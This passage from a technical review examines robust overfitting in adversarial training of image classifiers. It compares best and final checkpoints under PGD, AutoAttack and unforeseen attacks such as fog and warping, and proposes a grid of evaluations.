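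Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, found the same pattern in a wider group of methods that emphasise difficult images. Almost all of them beat ordinary adversarial training under PGD-20. But under AutoAttack, a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 48.0% robust accuracy with ordinary adversarial training, compared with 37.7% with GAIRAT and 39.6% with MAIL, which weights images by the margin between class probabilities.

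They then compared logit margins, the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest logit of any wrong class. After ordinary training, the training images formed two groups, one with large margins and one with small. After the weighted methods, nearly all the margins were close to zero. Lowering the weight on easy images had reduced their margins, but raising the weight on difficult images had not increased theirs.

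Whether a small margin is a weakness depends on how fast the logits can change within the budget. But Kanai and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the margins. For the 40% of images in each batch with the smallest margins, they switched to a loss that pushes the correct logit up and each wrong logit down separately. Margins grew, and AutoAttack accuracy rose to 49.4%.

Yu and colleagues cite the work on GAIRAT to explain why loss scaling fails under AutoAttack. The comparison is inexact because GAIRAT puts more weight on difficult images, while loss scaling puts more on easy ones. They don't report testing their own models with a logit-scaling attack, so it isn't clear which of the two gradient problems affects them. AutoAttack can detect both, because one of its PGD versions uses a loss that doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by the same factor, and Square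 Attack needs no gradients.

### TRADES and PGD training on SVHN

Two models can also end up about equally robust after very different losses. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on SVHN with PGD training and with TRADES:

| Attack | PGD training, best | PGD training, final | Gap | TRADES, best | TRADES, final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 54.51% | 46.97% | 7.54 points | 59.50% | 57.04% | 2.46 points |
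| PGD-1000 | 52.22% | 42.85% | 9.37 points | 52.78% | 50.17% | 2.61 points |
| C&W, 1,000 steps | 48.66% | 44.13% | 4.53 points | 52.76% | 50.53% | 2.23 points |
| AutoAttack | 46.61% | 38.24% | 8.37 points | 40.36% | 38.88% | 1.48 points |

Under PGD-10, TRADES has a much smaller gap than PGD training, and its final model is 10 points more robust. Under AutoAttack, its gap is still much smaller, but the final models differ by only 0.64 points, and the best checkpoint of PGD training is 6.25 points more robust than that of TRADES. PGD training is therefore the better choice for a developer who can stop early, although one who used only PGD-10 would have chosen TRADES.

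Two other papers found TRADES more robust than ordinary adversarial training on SVHN at the best checkpoint. Kanai and colleagues measured an AutoAttack accuracy of 49.4% for TRADES and 45.6% for ordinary adversarial training, averaged over three runs. Liu and colleagues, who proposed parameter interpolation, list 46.59% and 43.02%. The low accuracy in the table may therefore come from the training settings that Dong and colleagues used. Their results show how a gap can mislead, but they don't establish that TRADES is generally weak on SVHN.

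### Inferences from a small gap

A small gap under one attack suggests that accuracy under that attack changed little between the two checkpoints, but it doesn't show how accurate either checkpoint is under another attack. For the loss-scaled PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 28.78 points at the best checkpoint and 29.94 at the final one. Because the two drops are nearly equal, the gap stays small even though accuracy falls by half.

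A small gap under one attack doesn't guarantee a small gap under another either. By the formula above, the gap stays about the same only if the stronger attack lowers the best and final accuracies by about the same amount. Liu and colleagues report CIFAR-100 results for CFA, a method that adjusts the training settings for each class. CFA's gap is 0.90 points under PGD-20 but 2.68 under AutoAttack, because its accuracy under AutoAttack is 6.38 points lower than under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint and 8.16 points lower at the final one. CFA's final model is 2.04 points more robust than the final TRADES model under PGD-20, but 1.12 points less robust under AutoAttack.

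A stronger attack can also change rankings at the best checkpoint. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 results, MART beats TRADES by 0.10 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 0.59 under AutoAttack. At the final checkpoint, MART trails by 2.11 points under PGD-20 and 3.15 under AutoAttack.

### AutoAttack in papers from 2025 and 2026

Not all recent papers run AutoAttack on both the best and last checkpoints. Liu and colleagues do so for eight methods on three datasets, after selecting the best checkpoint with PGD-20. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also tests both checkpoints under several attacks.

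Other papers use AutoAttack for only part of the evaluation or measure the gap with PGD alone. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses PGD-10 in its main tables of best and final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 3.36 points for the new method and 7.75 for PGD training. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* includes AutoAttack in its tests of robust accuracy but doesn't normally use it to measure the train–test gap.

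For single-step training, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, give AutoAttack results at both checkpoints. Their method, DDG, uses larger training budgets for images that the network classifies confidently and smaller ones for the rest. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

| Method | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
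|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDG | 60.44% | 59.70% | 48.08% | 48.06% |
| FGSM-PGK | 56.14% | 55.79% | 48.94% | 48.85% |
| FGSM-PGI | 55.26% | 55.26% | 48.60% | 48.60% |

DDG's robust accuracy is similar at the best and final checkpoints under both attacks, but its lead of more than 4 points under PGD-10 becomes a small deficit under AutoAttack. The small gaps between checkpoints are also weaker evidence against overfitting than they seem, because the 110-epoch schedule ends only ten epochs after the first learning rate cut. Several of the older methods in the comparison have identical results at both checkpoints.

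Zhao and colleagues suggest that PGD pushes an image away from its class towards any wrong class, while C&W targets the wrong class that is easiest to reach. This fits the gradient formula above, in which cross-entropy spreads the search over all the wrong classes. In their experiments, strengthening the part of DDG that suppresses the most likely wrong class raised PGD-10 accuracy from 58.77% to 60.10% but lowered C&W accuracy from 51.02% to 50.75%.

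The attack used to select the checkpoint also needs to be strong enough. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports a single-step training run in which accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% as robustness to PGD-10 collapsed. A researcher selecting checkpoints with the three-step attack could have picked a collapsed model as the best one and found no gap between best and final robust accuracy.

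Anyone reporting a best–final gap can guard against these problems with a few checks:

1. Run AutoAttack on both checkpoints and print both accuracies beside the gap.
2. Compare the drop from PGD to AutoAttack with the drop for ordinary PGD training on the same dataset and network. A much larger drop means that PGD is a poor guide to the new model.
3. If the drop is unusually large, run AutoAttack on a sample of validation images at several other checkpoints too, because the checkpoint that PGD selected may not be the most robust one.
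4. Look for results that are out of order. On SVHN, Liu and colleagues list the best checkpoint of RAT at 44.15% under C&W but 46.10% under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger test. The final AutoAttack accuracy in that row, 22.40%, is identical to RAT's result on CIFAR-100, so the printed gap of 23.70 points is probably a copying error.

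## Attacks outside the training budget

Real attackers don't have to keep to the budget that a developer chose for training. They can make smaller or larger changes, measure size in another norm, or alter the image in a different way, for example by rotating it. To study the size of the change alone, one keeps the best and final checkpoints from the original run and varies only the test budget ε′:

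G(ε′) = R(θ_best; ε′) − R(θ_final; ε′)

In most published results, this gap is several points at the training budget and slightly negative at ε′ = 0, where it is a difference in clean accuracy.

An image's margin is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it, or zero if the network is already wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε′ is the share of test images with a margin above ε′, and clean accuracy is the share with a margin above zero. Late training can raise clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy at 8/255, because it can leave more images with a margin above zero but fewer with a margin above 8/255.

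### Clean accuracy at the best and final checkpoints

Rice and colleagues measured clean error in twelve settings. In eight of them, the final model was slightly more accurate on clean images than the best checkpoint. This table shows three of the eight, followed by the four exceptions:

| Dataset and norm | Training method | Gap in clean accuracy | Gap at the training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | PGD | −0.5 points | 8.2 points |
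| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | FGSM | −1.2 points | 6.1 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | PGD | −1.4 points | 6.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | PGD | 2.4 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | TRADES | 18.2 points | 4.6 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | PGD | 13.5 points | 22.8 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | PGD | 23.1 points | 31.8 points |

In the first row, the gap changes sign somewhere between 0 and 8/255. A developer who cares only about clean images would choose the final model, and one who expects attacks at 8/255 would choose the best checkpoint.

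Some of the exceptions are weak evidence. The clean error of the ImageNet ℓ∞ model had a standard deviation of 14.32 points over the last five epochs, so its gap of 13.5 points is very uncertain. Rice and colleagues found no published settings for TRADES in ℓ2, so they reused those of their PGD attack. Even the best checkpoint of that run had a robust error of 53.6%, compared with 28.4% for PGD training, so the settings may have been unsuitable.

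Final models with similar clean accuracy can also differ greatly in robustness. Lee and Chung studied adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match the outputs of a robust teacher network on attacked images. They trained students with five distillation methods and two teachers. One teacher was confident about training images that the student could not learn robustly, and the other was uncertain about them. The students' robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points with the confident teacher and 0.53 points with the uncertain one. Final AutoAttack accuracy was 40.68% with the confident teacher and 50.59% with the uncertain one, while clean accuracy was 84.33% and 85.10%, respectively.

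### Test images that lose their robustness

With PGD training, 10.21% of test images were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last. Lee and Chung also tested the last checkpoint on these images at budgets from 0 to 8/255. Without any perturbation, it classified more than 95% of them correctly, about the same share as for images that stayed robust. Its accuracy dropped sharply as the budget grew and was close to zero at 8/255. The corresponding images in the TRADES runs followed the same pattern.

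The value at 8/255 is near zero because Lee and Chung chose images that the last model misclassifies at that budget. The result without perturbation is more informative. If the last model misclassifies fewer than 5% of the lost images, those errors lower its clean accuracy by at most about 0.5 points. At 8/255, errors on the same images lower its robust accuracy by 10.21 points.

For nearly all the lost images, the margin has therefore shrunk from above 8/255 to between 0 and 8/255. It is less clear how far the typical margin has moved, because Lee and Chung don't give a matching curve for the best checkpoint, and an image counts as lost whether its margin falls from 8.1/255 to 7.9/255 or from 12/255 to 1/255. One could measure the shrinkage by running FAB, AutoAttack's search for the smallest successful change, on each lost image at both checkpoints.

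Lee and Chung attribute the shrinkage to memorised noise. They trained 60 ResNet-18 models with six methods and found 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that every model, at its most robust epoch, misclassified under attack. They then shuffled the labels of these images and repeated PGD training. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on them, and its robust test accuracy declined as it had with the correct labels. This suggests the network fits these images by memorising arbitrary patterns.

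In the theoretical model, the network keeps the useful features it learned earlier, so it stays accurate on clean images. But an attacker can add the memorised patterns to a test image and outweigh those features. The theory covers a two-layer network with simplified data, so the experiment with shuffled labels is the stronger evidence for real networks.

### Test budgets below the training budget

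If overfitting mainly shrinks margins, reducing it should help more at large test budgets than at small ones. Results in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* fit this prediction. Unlike PGD training, its method, SR-WDRO, penalizes the attack for distance instead of setting a hard limit, and gives extra weight in the training loss to the images in each batch with the highest loss.

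The paper trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at three budgets. The last row adds their clean accuracy:

| Test budget | PGD training | SR-WDRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.62% | 44.06% | +2.44 points |
| 6/255 | 53.30% | 55.09% | +1.79 points |
| 4/255 | 65.18% | 65.76% | +0.58 points |
| 0 | 84.80% | 83.34% | −1.46 points |

The advantage of SR-WDRO shrinks steadily as the attack budget decreases, and it reverses on clean images. Linear interpolation between the last two rows puts the crossover at about 3/255. The paper describes these results as a consistent improvement at smaller budgets, which is true down to 4/255.

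These differences compare two training methods, so they are not best–final gaps. Both methods appear to be tested at their final checkpoints, since the accuracies are far below those of the best ones. SR-WDRO also changes the training attack, which could affect small and large budgets differently even without overfitting. Testing the best and final PGD checkpoints at the same four budgets would separate the effect of overfitting from that of the changed attack.

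The paper also reports robustness at 8/255 for models trained at larger budgets. With PGD training, accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 45.16% for a training budget of 8/255 to 46.98% for 10/255 and 48.99% for 12/255, while clean accuracy fell from 84.80% to 79.55%. These also appear to be final models. The model trained at 12/255 had lost 7.63 points from its peak robust accuracy at that budget, but at 8/255 it was 3.83 points more robust than the final model trained at 8/255. The best checkpoint trained at 8/255 did better than either, with 52.91%. A model can therefore have a large gap at its training budget and still be relatively robust at a smaller one.

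### Other norms

Robustness in one norm guarantees robustness in another only when the first budget contains every change that the second allows. An ℓ2 change of length 8/255 can't move any single value by more than 8/255, so a model that resists every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 also resists every ℓ2 change of that length. But the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 128/255, is sixteen times as large, and ℓ∞ training at 8/255 never includes images where the attacker concentrates that entire change in a few values.

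Experiments show some transfer of robustness beyond these guarantees. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against PGD in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and an InceptionV3 network against PGD in ℓ∞ only. When tested with other attacks and norms, the models resisted certain unseen attacks, and some attacks in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes to all the input values, caused only a minor drop in accuracy. A minor drop can mean that the model is robust or that the ℓ1 budget was small, so interpreting it requires a comparison with a model trained against the same attack.

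### Weather, warping and other unforeseen changes

Many changes that leave a picture easy to recognise far exceed any usual ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. For example, rotating a photograph slightly can change pixels along a sharp edge by more than 100 levels.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a set of six test attacks for models trained in ℓ∞ or ℓ2. Besides an ℓ1 attack, it includes these five:

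- Elastic warps the image by shifting its pixels smoothly.
- JPEG changes the frequency values that a compressed image file stores.
- Fog covers the image with a fog-like pattern.
- Snow adds snowflakes and adjusts their brightness and direction.
- Gabor overlays striped noise and adjusts features such as its orientation.

The attacker optimises each change to the image to cause errors. Random versions of the four new attacks (JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor) had little effect on the classifiers, so testing with random snow would miss most of their weakness to optimised snow.

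The attacks have no common unit of size, so Kang and colleagues compare each model with models trained specifically against the same attack. Their score for an attack A uses six sizes ε₁ to ε₆:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the tested model's accuracy, and ATA is the best accuracy reached by training against A. A score of 50 means that the model is half as accurate under A as the models trained against A. mUAR is the mean score over the six attacks.

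They trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. These are some of the results for ℓ∞ training:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against ℓ2 | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
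| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training triples the mean score on the unforeseen attacks, so some robustness transfers. But as the training budget grows from 4/255 to 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rises by 17 points while the mean score falls by almost 5. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models fit the ℓ∞ attack at the expense of other kinds of robustness. Lower clean accuracy probably explains part of the fall, since a model that classifies fewer clean images correctly has fewer that can stay correct under attack. ℓ2 training gives a higher mean score, but its best result is only 50.7.

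Testing at a single attack size can also mislead. One ℓ2-trained model seemed to defend well against small elastic warping but failed against larger warping. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found the same problem with changes in the data distribution: a model's advantage may disappear when the change is only slightly stronger.

Training against several norms can make a model more robust to attacks it wasn't trained on. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models* (2021) tested this with Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, using attacks outside the usual norms. The union score counts an image only if the model resists every attack. Two multi-norm methods, MAX and E-AT, scored almost twice as high as the best model without multi-norm training. E-AT also beat perceptual adversarial training, which limits changes by a learned measure of how different two images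 look. Among the models trained in one norm, the most robust one varied by attack.

All these experiments compare models from different training runs. A brief literature search found no study that tests the best and final checkpoints of one run on such attacks, though one may exist. The comparison matters in practice because developers are unlikely to have access to every attack or corruption that their system will face, as Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) point out in a revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*.

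### Why one gap doesn't determine another

The gap at the training budget reveals little about the gap under another attack, even a weaker one. In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust and clean accuracies were 56.8% and 86.1% at the best checkpoint and 48.6% and 86.6% at the end. If the robust accuracies are exact and a new attack uses only some of the changes that the training budget allows, each model's accuracy under the new attack must lie between its robust and clean accuracies. The new gap could therefore be anywhere from 56.8 − 86.6 = −29.8 points to 86.1 − 48.6 = 37.5 points.

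The robust accuracies no longer set a lower limit on accuracy when an attack is outside the training budget. Either model's accuracy could be as low as zero, and the gap could be anywhere from −86.6 to 86.1 points. Gaps near these extremes are unlikely, but only a test under the new attack can narrow the range.

The best epoch may also differ between attacks. Let A be the attack that selects the best checkpoint and B another attack. The full loss of robustness to B since its own peak is:

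maxₜ R_B(θₜ) − R_B(θ_final) = [maxₜ R_B(θₜ) − R_B(θ_best,A)] + [R_B(θ_best,A) − R_B(θ_final)]

The first bracket is the accuracy under B that had already been lost when accuracy under A peaked, and the second is the gap measured by testing B on only the A-selected and final checkpoints. Suppose accuracy under an adversarial fog attack is 40% at epoch 60, 36% at epoch 105 and 35% at epoch 200, while accuracy under PGD peaks at epoch 105. Testing only epochs 105 and 200 shows a loss of 1 point, but the model has lost 5 points since epoch 60. The first bracket can also be large when the second is negative, so a final model that beats the PGD-selected checkpoint under B may still be well below its earlier peak.

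### Evidence that robustness is lost more widely

A model that loses robustness to PGD may also lose robustness to other attacks. A smaller margin makes it easier for other perturbations in the same direction to change the prediction, and memorised patterns that help one attack succeed might help another.

The connection is clearest for random noise. According to the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), increasing a network's ℓ2 margins provably makes it more robust to random noise. If the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance m, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value pushes the image across the boundary with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, or about 25 pixel levels, shrinking m from 0.5 to 0.3 raises this probability from about 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in 740.

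The image has become more vulnerable to noise, as the theory predicts, but random noise would still almost never cause an error. However, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, who would always have failed before, could now succeed every time. Overfitting could therefore cause a large gap under attack and a negligible one under random noise, even though both come from the same reduction in margin.

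*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 models by the probability that each prediction stays correct under random perturbations. In most cases, adversarial training improved this probability more than methods designed to improve it. However, the paper measures overfitting by comparing results on training and test data, so it doesn't show whether the probability falls between the best and final checkpoints.

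Robustness can also carry over to different data. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust models on images from several domains and found that their robustness extended to a domain not used in training. This result concerns new images, so it doesn't establish transfer to a new kind of attack.

*RobustBench* (2020) found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and on images from other sources. It also notes that higher robust accuracy often comes with higher clean accuracy, which could explain much of this correlation. Within a single training run, however, robust accuracy typically falls after its peak while clean accuracy rises slightly. The correlation therefore doesn't predict whether the final checkpoint will be more or less accurate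 on corrupted images than the best one.

These results make it plausible that models also lose robustness to attacks outside the training budget, particularly small or random changes to the input. But a model can gain general robustness from adversarial training and then lose robustness only to certain attacks in its last hundred epochs.

### A grid of checkpoints, attacks and budgets

Testing many checkpoints from one run under many attacks would settle the question. A reasonable grid would have 25 checkpoints, most of them around the first learning rate cut, and eight attacks at six sizes each. The attacks should include ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, warping, weather effects and random noise. With 1,000 validation images and 100 steps per attack, the grid needs about 120 million gradient computations. A standard run of 200 epochs with PGD-10 needs about 110 million, so the evaluation would take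 roughly as much computation as training the model once.

The attack sizes need to be chosen carefully, because an attack that always fails or always succeeds gives a gap near zero for any pair of checkpoints. Kang and colleagues start from the largest size that barely lowers the accuracy of a specially trained model, then increase the size until the model's accuracy drops below 25% or the images start to confuse people. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the average ℓ2 length of each unseen attack, which allows a rough comparison with the training attack.

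For each attack and size, the researcher would choose the best checkpoint on the validation images and then test it, the PGD-selected checkpoint and the final one on all 10,000 test images. The score of Kang and colleagues can summarise the six sizes. Its denominator is the same for both checkpoints, so the difference in scores is a scaled sum of the ordinary gaps:

UAR_best − UAR_final = 100 × Σₖ G(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

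The shape of the curves would distinguish between these possibilities:

- If robustness declines in general, accuracy under most attacks should peak at about the same epoch as under PGD and then fall.
- If the network loses robustness only to attacks similar to the training attack, accuracy under the others should stay level or keep rising.
- If margins shrink but the network still recognises the images, the gap should be small at the smallest sizes of each attack and grow with size, at least until the attack also defeats the best checkpoint.

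The experiment should also include a method that closes the PGD gap, such as ReBAT or training on a large generated dataset. If accuracy under fog or warping falls late in ordinary PGD training but not with these methods, the two declines probably have a common cause. If it falls in both cases, closing the PGD gap has not protected the model against those attacks. Each kind of run needs at least three seeds, because with dozens of combinations of attack and size, a few will show a gap of a point or two by chance.
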